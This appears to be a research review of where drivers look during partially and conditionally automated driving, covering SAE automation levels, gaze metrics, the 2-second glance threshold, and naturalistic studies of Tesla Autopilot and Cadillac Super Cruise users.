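# Where drivers look during partially and conditionally automated driving, and what their gaze predicts

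## Levels of automation and the measures of gaze

Driving automation is hardware and software that does some or all of the driving for long stretches, unlike anti-lock brakes, which act only for a moment. Many new cars can hold their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, and a few can drive themselves in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. Drivers have less reason to watch the road while the car does this. Researchers measure how much drivers look away, and study whether those who were looking away take back control more slowly or crash more often. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, reports that safety researchers have counted inattention among the major causes of accidents since at least the late 1930s.

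### Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). This report covers Levels 2 and 3, which differ mainly in whether the driver may look away from the road. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible, must watch the road throughout and "must constantly supervise" the system (SAE International, 2021). At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request.

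*Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia, 2026) describes MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Mercedes system that can take a car through city streets from starting point to destination. Mercedes nonetheless classes it as Level 2, so the driver has to pay attention for the whole trip.

"Constantly" is less strict than it sounds. A note in an earlier edition of the full standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2018), says that monitoring the road does not require looking at it without a break, because people who drive by hand also read signs, set the heating and tune the radio. Kircher, Kujala and Ahlstrom say that drivers look ahead roughly 80% of the time in ordinary driving, and they regard looking away at the right moment as an essential part of driving safely. So a Level 2 driver has a duty to supervise, but there is no figure for how much looking is enough.

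For Level 3, the same 2018 edition replaces monitoring with what SAE calls receptivity. The driver need not watch the road but must be able to notice a request and act on it, as a person can notice a fire alarm without watching it. SAE also expects the driver to notice, without any request, a gross mechanical failure such as a broken tie rod that pulls the car to one side, but not mirror glass that falls off unseen.

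The levels of automation describe the driver's role. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) assigns each level by what the designers expect of the driver, so a driver who neglects the road still has that role. Where drivers actually look has to be measured separately.

### How automation ends

Automation can stop doing its job in three ways, and they leave the driver with very different amounts of time.

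The driver may switch the automation off by braking, steering or pressing a button. Because the driver starts this disengagement, they have had a chance to look up first.

The car may instead issue a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume control. At Level 3 the system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. ISO and SAE International give the example of a car that loses one of its radar sensors, alerts the driver, and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down, to give the driver time to resume control. Lower levels have no such requirement. In the matching example for Level 1, where the car only steers or only controls speed, a camera fails, a message appears, and the steering support ends at the same moment.

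A silent failure comes with no warning. For example, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, may lose that gap in a bend, and the driver then has to see the problem and brake. The standard counts only a malfunction as a "system failure", not a temporary lapse within the system's design limits. When neither comes with a warning, the distinction makes no practical difference to the driver, and at Level 2 a driver who is looking elsewhere may have no other cue.

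### Counting glances

A glance is a period in which the eyes stay within one area, such as the road ahead or the phone. An off-road glance is one at anything other than the road ahead. Percent road centre (PRC) is the share of time the driver's gaze is on the road ahead. Some researchers instead use the term for gaze concentrated in a narrow circle, where a high value can mean a fixed stare. The other two common measures are the longest off-road glance and the share of off-road glances that last more than 2 seconds.

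Researchers get these numbers from an eye tracker or from video that people label frame by frame. For *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) recorded drivers at ten frames a second. Coders assigned each frame to one of eight areas, including the road, the mirrors, the instrument cluster (the display behind the steering wheel) and handheld items, or marked it as unknown. The researchers calculated PRC by dividing the number of frames with gaze on the road by the number with a known gaze direction. Manual coding is slow, but a person can distinguish a glance at a phone from a glance at the lap.

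An eye tracker uses cameras and software to compute the direction of gaze many times a second, without a human coder. Researchers can use the resulting angles to calculate gaze dispersion, or how widely the gaze spreads over the scene. The tracker can lose the eyes behind sunglasses or when the head turns far. A US Department of Transportation report from the Volpe Center identified the share of time with eyes off the road, over a window of about 5 seconds, as a measure that trackers suitable for production cars can record.

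Small differences in how glances are coded change the results. Some analyses count mirror checks as off-road glances, while others do not. Victor and colleagues counted the time the eyes take to reach a target as part of the glance at it, which makes every glance slightly longer.

PRC alone can hide important differences in how long drivers look away at a time. Suppose two drivers each look at the road for 75% of a 30-second period, so each looks away for 7.5 seconds in total. The first looks away five times, at even intervals, for 1.5 seconds each time. The second looks away once, for the full 7.5 seconds. At 110 km/h, the first driver travels about 46 metres during each glance away, and the second travels about 230 metres.

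| Measure | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| PRC | 75% | 75% |
| Longest off-road glance | 1.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Share of off-road glances over 2 s | 0% | 100% |
| Longest stretch driven blind | 46 m | 229 m |
| Most off-road time in any 6 s | 1.5 s | 6 s |

The share of glances over 2 seconds also has a weakness. If the second driver had also made nine quick checks of the speedometer, the share would fall from 100% to 10%, but the driver would still have travelled 229 metres during the long glance. Anyone comparing two systems needs at least PRC and the longest glance.

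### The takeover clock

Takeover time is the time from the request, or from the event if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate control action. The time budget is the time from the request or event to the point where the car would crash or leave the conditions it can handle. Takeover time is only meaningful relative to the time budget, because a driver who takes over in 3 seconds has ample time if the budget is 10 seconds but is too late if it is 2.

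Published takeover times, typically a few seconds, are hard to compare because researchers measure them to different endpoints. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers on Level 3. Thirty measured the time until the automation switched off, 25 until the first manoeuvre, and 14 until the driver returned a hand to the wheel or a foot to the pedal. The most common definition of a first manoeuvre was 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel, but the steering thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees.

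Suppose a driver has both hands on the wheel 1.4 seconds after a takeover request, presses the off button at 2.3 seconds, and passes 2 degrees of steering at 3.1 seconds and 10 degrees at 4.0 seconds. The response time could be any of these four values, depending on which action counts as the response, and the longest is nearly three times the shortest.

Choosing when to start timing a takeover is easier at Level 3, where Cao and colleagues found that researchers consistently started at the takeover request. A silent failure has no request, so the researcher has to choose an event, such as the moment the steering gives out or the moment a stopped car comes into view. If those are two seconds apart, the resulting takeover times will also differ by two seconds.

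Some researchers also time the driver's first look at the road after a request. Pipkorn and colleagues warn that this measure can overstate the driver's attention, because the driver may look up once and then look away again. They prefer to calculate PRC over a set interval after the request.

### Where the 2-second threshold comes from

The threshold comes from naturalistic studies, in which researchers use cameras and sensors to record people's everyday driving and set no tasks. The first was the 100-Car study, which gathered data in an American metropolitan area over 18 months. The drivers had no automation of the kind described above. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) examined the crashes and near-crashes in which the recorded driver was at fault. For each one, they took the 6 seconds from 5 seconds before the trouble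 began (when a car ahead braked, for example) to 1 second after, and totaled the time the driver's eyes were off the road ahead for any reason, including checking mirrors and closing their eyes. They did the same for 5,000 stretches of ordinary driving.

They then compared the two sets with an odds ratio, (A × D) / (B × C). A is the number of crashes and near-crashes in which the driver looked away from the road for a given amount of time, and B is the number in which the driver did not look away. C and D are the same counts for ordinary driving. A value of 1 means no difference in risk.

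| Total time off the road in 6 s | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 s | 1.31 | 0.91–1.89 |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 0.82 | 0.60–1.13 |
| 1 to 1.5 s | 0.92 | 0.65–1.31 |
| 1.5 to 2 s | 1.26 | 0.89–1.79 |
| Over 2 s | 2.19 | 1.72–2.78 |

Only the ratio in the last row differs reliably from 1. Leaving out glances at mirrors and side windows raised it slightly, to 2.27. Klauer and colleagues attributed about 23% of the at-fault crashes and near-crashes to these long totals, or 19% with those glances left out.

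The 2 seconds here is total glance time within the window, so two glances of 1.1 seconds each fall in the bottom row. Klauer and colleagues blur the difference between a total and a single glance when they write of "eyeglances greater than 2 seconds" and suggest teaching drivers to look back at the road at least once every 2 seconds. The popular rule about single glances comes more from that looser wording than from the table.

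A second team, Victor, Dozza and colleagues (2015), repeated the analysis in *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, using newer recordings from SHRP 2, the second Strategic Highway Research Program in the United States. They looked only at situations that lead to rear-end crashes. For totals over 2 seconds, they found an odds ratio of 2.1 for crashes and near-crashes combined (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6), and again no reliable increase for shorter totals. This closely matches the earlier result and comes from separate data, so the doubling of risk in manual driving seems solid.

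Their other results make the threshold look much less special. The odds ratios were higher when they measured the share of time drivers looked off the road in short windows. The best single predictor was the share between 3 seconds and 1 second before the crash, or before the closest approach in a near-crash. Victor and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 5.9 for drivers who looked away for that whole window, compared with drivers who watched the road throughout. This measure is the complement of PRC, calculated over 2 seconds, so PRC can be a strong predictor if the window is short and well placed.

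Most of the crashes in the sample involved glances shorter than 2 seconds. Victor and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between how long a glance lasts and how fast the situation changes. Drivers typically looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to shrink, and looked back too late. They seldom looked away when they were already closing on the car. Long glances are rare in manual driving, so many crashes come from a fairly short glance at a very unlucky moment.

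### Why the threshold may not carry over

The risk figures come from people who were steering and chose when to look away. In a study of car following for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, drivers tended to glance away when the car ahead was neither growing nor shrinking in their view, which is sensible unless that car brakes suddenly. Manual drivers also set the gap and know what their car is doing because they control it. With automation on, the system sets the gap, and the driver may have a poorer idea of what it has detected. A 2-second glance in those conditions could carry a different risk from one by a driver who has just checked the road and judged it safe to look away.

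Automation also changes what happens during a glance, which could make the glance safer or riskier. A car that holds its lane and brakes for slower traffic handles the situation from which Victor and colleagues drew their figures, so while the system works, a 3-second glance might be safer than in manual driving. If the system fails silently, the driver loses that protection without knowing it. The crashes that remain would be a different set, with their own relation to gaze, which cannot be inferred from the manual data.

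The 100-Car analysis also covers too narrow a range to show much about whether 20 seconds is worse than 5. It groups all durations from just over 2 seconds to 6 seconds in one row, and its window is too short to contain all of the 7.5-second glance in the example above.

The 2-second threshold loses its original purpose at Level 3, because the driver is allowed to look away for minutes. It does not measure whether the driver can look up, understand the scene and act within the time budget, which is what matters at that level.

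## Tesla Autopilot owners on the highway

Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring feature called Autosteer. In the years researchers filmed its users, Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The car checked for this with a torque sensor, which responds only when the driver turns the wheel slightly. It did not monitor the driver's eyes, so a driver could look at a phone for a long time and still pass the check by nudging the wheel occasionally.

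### Before and after switching off

Much of the evidence on where Tesla Autopilot owners look on the highway comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes a large naturalistic project that records how people use automation in everyday driving. The Tesla owners in it drove Model S and Model X cars, according to Electrek, and recording began in 2016.

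Cameras filmed the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead, while other equipment logged position, motion and the car's internal messages. Banerjee, Joshi and colleagues (2020) later used the Autopilot footage to train glance-recognition software in *Driver Glance Classification In-the-wild*, and reported that the instrumented fleet had 29 vehicles. One person coded each video, and the MIT team checked how well different coders agreed.

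*Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2020) is an early analysis of moments in these recordings when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off on a highway and nothing dangerous was happening. It compares each driver's glances before and after the disengagement. Both sets of glances come from the same driver on the same trip, so differences between cautious and careless drivers cannot explain a change in gaze.

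In a follow-up, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 disengagements. Before switching Autopilot off, drivers looked less at the road and more at areas unrelated to driving than they did afterwards. With Autopilot on, they looked most often, and for longest, down or at the centre screen, and 22% of those glances exceeded 2 seconds. ScienceAlert's news report on the research gives 4% for manual driving, but that figure is less secure than the 22% because the press is the only source for it here.

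Drivers also checked their mirrors and side windows less with Autopilot on. Morando and colleagues class these as driving-related off-road glances. A single off-road percentage that includes them understates how much less drivers looked at screens and laps in manual driving, because they also checked their mirrors more.

The same team also examined whether attention declines gradually while the automation is running. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic from switching Autopilot on to switching it off. Glances down and to the centre screen rose above 18% immediately after drivers switched it on, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Both stayed at the new level until drivers were about to switch it off. Boredom that builds up over a long drive is therefore a poor explanation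 for these changes. The owners seem to have adopted a settled way of driving with Autopilot as soon as it was on.

### Simulating where drivers look

The model in the 290-disengagement paper generates artificial glance sequences. It uses the probability that a glance at a particular area lasts a particular time, and the probability that the eyes then move from that area to each of the others. Both sets of probabilities differ according to whether Autopilot is on. To simulate a driver, a researcher starts with the eyes on one area, draws a glance duration at random, draws the next area, and repeats until the sequence is long enough.

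Both parts are Bayesian generalized linear mixed models. A mixed model lets each driver differ from the average, so a few people who look away a lot are not treated as typical. A Bayesian model gives its estimates as ranges of plausible values, which matters with only 290 events. *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, by Morando, Victor and Dozza, had already applied the same kind of statistics to eye-tracking data from manual and automated driving.

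The model needs the durations of glances both on and off the road, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a driver alternates between 4 seconds on the road and 1 second off it. The off-road share is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. If the off-road glances lengthen to 1.5 seconds and the on-road glances stay the same, the share rises to 1.5 / 5.5, or 27%. To stay at 20%, the driver would have to look at the road for 6 seconds at a time. Morando and colleagues found little change in how long Tesla drivers' on-road glances lasted, and concluded that longer glances ahead did not compensate for the extra time off the road.

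The model is proposed as a reference for safety assessment and for setting the targets of systems that manage driver attention. For example, an engineer could simulate a car ahead braking, run the simulation with thousands of generated glance sequences, and count how often the driver is looking off the road at the most critical moment. The engineer could also use the simulation to estimate how much it would help to alert drivers after 3 seconds of looking off the road. But the model is based on uneventful driving, so the engineer would still have to assume how people's glances change as a hazard develops.

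### The longest glances

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) studied the rare glances that last far too long, which are hard to see in averages. Ten people drove a Tesla Model S for a week on their daily commute along a busy stretch of interstate, and were told to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. Analysts coded the video of their faces by hand.

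The ten drivers in Gaspar and Carney's study spent 74% of glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances and had longer maximum total eyes-off-road time, which adds up the glances in a cluster of looks away from the road. The total matters because a driver can read a message in four quick looks without any of them exceeding 2 seconds. Gaspar and Carney suggest that people may be more willing to make long "outlier" glances when the car is steering. Such glances are rare, so in a sample of ten, one driver with a bad habit could account for many of the longest ones.

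For three days, Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, filmed 16 Tesla owners who used Autopilot daily. Their off-road glances were somewhat like those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, but much more variable. Some owners kept their hands mostly on the wheel and others mostly off. This made no difference to where they looked, so the steering wheel may be a poor way for the car to judge attention.

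### A month with Autopilot

The owners in these studies had already formed their habits. To see habits form, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, and the MIT group analyzed data from 14 people who had never used partial automation. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each person had 90 minutes of training and then a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The software versions date from 2021 and 2022. The car had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor the driver.

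When the torque sensor detected no input, the car showed a small icon of hands on a wheel, a text message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the car added tones, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 reminders, of which 72 went beyond the first, silent stage.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Average length of a first-stage reminder |
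|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 3.45 s |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 3.00 s |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 3.00 s |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 3.08 s |

By the fourth week, a driver was getting a reminder about every 3 miles and ending it a little sooner. Mueller and colleagues think drivers had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone and what would end a reminder. Drivers ended two thirds of the reminders by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee.

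Drivers whose hands were off the wheel were no faster to put one back in week 4 (2.81 seconds) than in week 1 (2.77 seconds). The clearer change was that they then took their hands away again about a second sooner than in week 1.

The researchers coded gaze from 10 seconds before each reminder to 10 seconds after it. They counted looking down or over the shoulder as off-road, and looking at mirrors or windows as on-road. The centre screen, the Model 3's only display, had its own category. Around first-stage reminders, the off-road share of gaze rose by 9 percentage points between the first week and the fourth (95% confidence interval 7 to 11). The share of time spent on non-driving tasks also rose by 9 points.

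Glances at the screen fell by 8 points over the same period, nearly canceling the 9-point rise in off-road glances. The drivers probably looked at the road and mirrors about as much at the end of the month as at the start. When they looked away, they looked less at the car's display and more at things below it. That is still a change for the worse, since a phone in the lap gives no information about the car, but it is a smaller change than a 9-point rise in looking away.

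Autopilot's reminders drew drivers' eyes off the road. Drivers looked at the road, mirrors and windows 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% after it. The share fell during the reminder because drivers turned to the screen, where a message asked them to move the steering wheel. Even drivers who were already looking ahead had to look away to read it.

Gaze did not clearly predict which reminders would escalate. Each additional 10 percentage points of time looking off the road was associated with 1.11 times the odds of escalation (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.44), but the analysis had only 30 escalated cases with usable video. Time on non-driving tasks was a better predictor (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 1.02 to 1.17). One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the month of data is more informative about how ordinary users adapt than about how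 the worst ones do.

Mueller and colleagues did not code gaze over whole trips, and they lost about a third of the first-stage reminders to darkness, sunglasses and similar problems. Their drivers were getting used to a new car as well as a new system. The researchers cannot say whether the drivers' behaviour had settled by week 4.

The same institutions found a similar drift in a Volvo, although they measured what drivers did with their hands, not where they looked. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, another Level 2 system, to 29 people for four weeks each. Two groups did more visual-manual tasks, such as eating or handling a phone, in the last two weeks than in the first two. A third group did such tasks for more than 30% of its time with Pilot Assist on from the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt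 limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The difference could be due to the third group's newer software, its inclusion of people who drove more on highways, or its training, which put more stress on the system's benefits.

### From gaze to risk

The 22% share of long glances does not establish that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous, and Morando and colleagues did not conclude that it does. The doubled risk linked to the 2-second threshold comes from manual driving, though IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) repeated it as recently as August 2026. CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) quotes Morando and colleagues' caution that nobody knows how much attention a driver needs with automation to match the safety of a conventional car, and that looking off the road does not automatically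 mean distraction.

The data also include no cases where a long glance ended badly, because every disengagement was non-critical and started by the driver. The comparison with manual driving may be biased as well. Someone who switches Autopilot off to take an exit has more reason to look at the road than someone cruising by hand, which would exaggerate the effect of automation. But the 16 owners changed their behaviour as they approached a disengagement, so they may have been more attentive in the seconds just before it than in the middle of the drive, which would understate the effect.

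Drivers may also look away because the road is easy. They tend to use Autopilot on calm highways, where a careful manual driver would also glance around more. Data on touchscreen use partly support this. In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022), drivers adapted their glances to speed and road curvature, so they were still judging the situation.

After the researchers accounted for speed and curvature, mean glances at the screen were still 20% longer with adaptive cruise control and lane centring on than in manual driving, and the odds of a long glance were about 3.6 times as high. Above 100 km/h, glances were 47% longer with both systems on than with cruise control alone. Easy roads are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although speed and curvature don't capture traffic, which also affects how easy a road is to drive.

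Longer glances away from the road can be a sensible response to a car that steers itself. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) simulates a driver who divides attention between the road and an in-car task. The simulated driver's glances at the task were longer when lane centring was on and shorter at higher speeds. Real drivers showed the same pattern in recordings from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. Whether longer glances are safe depends on whether the driver correctly judges what the system can handle. The MIT team suspects that some drivers misjudge this, and that a system that usually performs well reinforces the mistake.

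The best reassuring evidence also comes from MIT. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, researchers annotated 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found more than 8,000 "tricky situations" among them. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these, responded promptly in 4.5%, and were slow or missed it in none. The researchers called this functional vigilance. If drivers looked away as much as the glance data suggest, they apparently looked back at the road in time to respond.

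The absence of slow responses is limited evidence, because the cars covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot (34.8% of 323,384). As a rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in a sample, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3 divided by the sample size. The true rate could therefore be as high as one slow response every 37,500 miles, a distance that Tesla's customers together cover many times a day. The study also started from disengagements, so it left out any hazard that the driver never noticed and that passed without harm. Federal investigators found that inattention played a major role in several fatal crashes with partial automation on.

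### Newer monitoring

Teslarati reports that Tesla now uses the cabin camera to monitor drivers' attentiveness. All these recordings predate that change, so a long look at a phone may now set off a warning that drivers in the MIT and IIHS studies would not have received. The camera could shorten the longest glances, but drivers could also learn the interval before a warning and work around it, as they did with the torque sensor.

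Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), handles city streets as well as highways and allows some hands-free driving. It was still Level 2 in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), so drivers must watch the road. No researchers appear to have published gaze measurements from 2025 or 2026 for either Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

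The available evidence is drivers' own accounts, from interviews with users of an earlier test version, Full Self-Driving Beta. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, people described growing complacent with Autopilot, including one stretch of 44 miles without looking up, but the researchers found no such evidence for the Beta. People are poor judges of how long they look away, and the Beta often needed correcting, which would keep almost anyone watching. Drivers might watch less with a smoother system.

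## Cadillac Super Cruise drivers when the system hands back control

Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, studied how drivers respond when Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, hands back control. Their recordings of drivers in the 2018 Cadillac CT6 come from the same MIT project as the Autopilot recordings, in which drivers chose when to switch the system off.

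### How Super Cruise hands back control

General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on limited-access highways that the company has mapped. A camera tracks the driver's head position, which the software uses to judge whether the driver is watching the road.

*Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, describes the system's warnings. If the driver seems to be looking away from the road, a light bar on the steering wheel flashes green. If the driver does not respond, the bar flashes red to request a takeover. The system goes straight to red when the problem is not the driver's attention, for example when it can no longer detect the lane markings or ice covers the radar. A driver who ignores the red light loses Super Cruise until they restart the car. If the driver still does not respond, the car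 stops in its lane.

Super Cruise keeps the car centred in its lane until the driver actively steers, so the takeover request comes before the disengagement. The SAE standard permits more abrupt disengagements at Level 2. Gershon and colleagues call the whole event a disengagement, but they measure time from the request.

### The drivers and the events

Fourteen people from the Boston area each drove an MIT-owned CT6 for a month between April 2018 and May 2019. All of them commuted by highway, and none had been in a police-reported crash in the previous year. Each driver had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

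Over 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, the system started 265 disengagements, or about one every 21 miles. The number per driver ranged from none to 52. Of the 265, 75% happened in daylight, 91% on a dry road, and about 3% in construction zones or tunnels. Gershon and colleagues analysed the 187 disengagements in which the cameras showed the driver's eyes and hands and the system had been on for at least 10 seconds.

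Coders labelled each video frame from 10 seconds before the takeover request to 10 seconds after it. They counted a look at a mirror or side window as an off-road glance. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer left out moments when the eyes were closed for longer than a blink, according to *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, an earlier conference version of the study.

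### Eyes and hands after the request

Before the request, drivers looked at the road 80% of the time. They had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time and both hands on it only 3% of the time.

Drivers began to shift their gaze from the road to the instrument cluster about 0.3 seconds after the request to take over. Their hands began to move at 0.6 seconds, and by 1.5 seconds most drivers had at least one hand on the wheel. They resumed steering about 2 seconds after the request, on average. They kept checking the cluster well after that, and the share of gaze on the road began to recover only after 6.1 seconds.

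| Where drivers looked | 10 s before | 10 s after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road ahead | 80% | 69% | −11 |
| Instrument cluster or steering wheel | 6% | 24% | +18 |
| Centre screen or lap | 8% | 3% | −5 |
| Mirrors and side windows (remainder) | about 6% | about 4% | about −2 |

Five of the 18 points that the instrument cluster gained were an improvement, because they came from the centre screen and the lap, where drivers look when they use a phone or choose music. Gershon and colleagues think drivers were putting such tasks aside. Most of the rest, 11 points, came from the road.

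Drivers looked off the road for about 3.1 of the 10 seconds after the request to take back control, compared with 2.0 of the 10 seconds before it. The conference paper reports that glances at the instrument cluster averaged 0.84 seconds after the request, so the 24% of those 10 seconds that drivers spent looking at the cluster works out at about three glances. Looks at the road also became shorter, with the 85th percentile falling from 6.6 seconds to 1.8. A driver who looks at the road for 1.8 seconds at a time can still see a car braking ahead, but has less time to judge how fast the gap is closing.

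Whether this is dangerous depends on the traffic. A driver who looks off the road 31% of the time does so for about 1.9 of every 6 seconds, just under the 2-second total at which the 100-Car study found a doubled risk in manual driving. During these handovers, though, the car was usually still controlling its speed, and it kept steering until the driver took over.

Gershon and colleagues calculated the 6.1 seconds from the average of all 187 events, using an algorithm that detects when a curve changes its behaviour. Individual drivers may have looked back at the road much sooner or later. The figure marks only the start of a recovery, since the road share stayed below its earlier level for the rest of the 10 seconds.

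### Why drivers looked at the cluster

Gershon and colleagues suggest that drivers were looking for the reason for the request or checking what the car was still doing. This makes sense on a dry road in daylight, where there may be nothing outside to explain the disengagement. In 89% of events, the system handed back only the steering while adaptive cruise control kept running, so drivers had to work out which controls they were now responsible for.

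Other explanations fit the same data. The light bar that flashes red is on the steering wheel, and the coders put the wheel in the same category as the cluster. Some of the extra "cluster" gaze may have been drivers looking at the alert, or at the wheel as they reached for it. Drivers could also switch Super Cruise back on within the 10 seconds, and some may have been watching the display to see when it was available again. The video shows only where drivers looked, so it can't be used to tell which of these reasons applied.

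Gershon and colleagues did not analyse the traffic around the car or the reason for each disengagement. A driver on an empty road has more time to study a display than one closing on a lorry, so an average over both kinds of event would hide the difference. The researchers recommend displays that make the reason for a disengagement easy to understand, which would help under most of these explanations.

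### Hands predicted takeover time, and nobody tested gaze

Drivers took 2.4 seconds to resume steering after the request if both hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it (p = 0.026). This was the study's only test of what predicts takeover time. Gershon and colleagues did not compare drivers who were looking at the road when the request came with those who were looking away, so the study does not show whether gaze before a handover affects the takeover.

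The extra 0.6 seconds may be simply the time it takes to reach for the wheel. But a hand on the wheel could also be a sign that the driver expected to take over, perhaps because an exit was coming up. Data from customers' cars suggest that expectation matters. LeBlanc and colleagues used records that 2,642 Cadillac CT6s from model years 2018 and 2019 sent to GM over 14 months. They modelled how long a takeover request lasted before the system detected that the driver was steering:

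| What led to the request | Share of requests | Modelled duration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver was already steering, e.g. onto an exit ramp | 12% | 1.73 s |
| Driver switched Super Cruise off without steering | 4% | 1.75 s |
| Driver had received an attention reminder | 24% | 2.66 s |
| System reached a limit, e.g. lost the lane markings | 58% | 2.77 s |
| System fault | 2% | 2.72 s |

Drivers responded about a second sooner when they had caused the takeover request themselves. The cars reported their status only once a second, and every request lasted at least 1 second by design, so only large differences like this one are reliable.

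The third row comes closest to testing the effect of gaze. These drivers had just been warned for seeming to look away, yet they took over about as fast as drivers whose system had reached a limit. If looking away slowed drivers a lot, this group should have been slower. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because the green light had already alerted them, and the camera also gives reminders when it loses track of the driver's face. The records contain no video, so nobody can check where these drivers were looking.

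Drivers in LeBlanc and colleagues' fleet study covered 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on, and there were no automatic crash notifications on compatible roads during the study. But when a takeover request came away from an exit and without an attention reminder beforehand, the odds of braking harder than 2.6 m/s² were about 2.2 times as high as in matched driving without Super Cruise. That estimate allows for the mild slowing that often goes with a disengagement. The researchers could not tell whether the driver or the car was braking. Either way, some handovers come just as traffic ahead is slowing, when it is riskier to look down at the instrument cluster.

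### Comparing Super Cruise with Autopilot

In one MIT study, Morando and colleagues found that drivers looked more at the road after switching Autopilot off. In the other, Super Cruise drivers looked at it less after a request to take control. The most obvious reason is that drivers who switch Autopilot off know why it is off, while those who get an unexpected red warning light have to find out what happened.

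Super Cruise drivers also seem to have been more attentive beforehand. They looked at the road, mirrors or side windows about 86% of the time, compared with 77% just before Autopilot's hands-on-wheel reminders in the IIHS and MIT study of borrowed Teslas. The camera may be one cause, since a Super Cruise driver who looked away for too long would see a green light and an Autopilot driver at that time would not. The roads may also matter, because Super Cruise worked only on mapped highways without junctions, but it is not clear whether this would make drivers more or less attentive.

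The Super Cruise drivers had borrowed their cars from MIT and may have been on their best behaviour. That could explain a difference from the Tesla owners in Morando's study, but not easily the difference from the IIHS and MIT study, whose drivers had also borrowed their cars. However, the Super Cruise gaze sample precedes a request to take back control that could come at any time, while the IIHS and MIT sample precedes a reminder that appeared because the driver had not moved the wheel.

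*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, an IIHS survey of owners, gives a reason to doubt that the camera is enough. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were both more likely than users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist to report doing things that took their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road. Super Cruise users were also the most likely to consider an activity unsafe in manual driving but safe with the system on. These are self-reports, and Super Cruise allows hands-off driving, so the finding does not contradict the video. But it suggests that volunteers in an MIT car may have been more careful than ordinary owners.

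Comparing the same kind of disengagement in Super Cruise and Autopilot would be more conclusive. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) studied naturalistic takeovers with both systems. However, drivers started these takeovers, according to a 2026 summary with the same title from Seeing Machines, the driver-monitoring company that took part. There seems to be no matching study of gaze when Autopilot hands back control.

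### Newer hands-free systems

The gaze data are now more than seven years old, and most of the newer field data do not include gaze. In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues followed 5,829 Super Cruise cars from model year 2021 over 2.8 million miles of hands-free driving. Drivers got at least one attention reminder in 49% of the periods when the system was on, and in 90% of cases they responded before it led to a takeover request. The reminder and response rates were almost the same in the 2018 and 2019 cars, at 47% and 91%. The researchers plan a third study with 10,000 cars from model year 2025.

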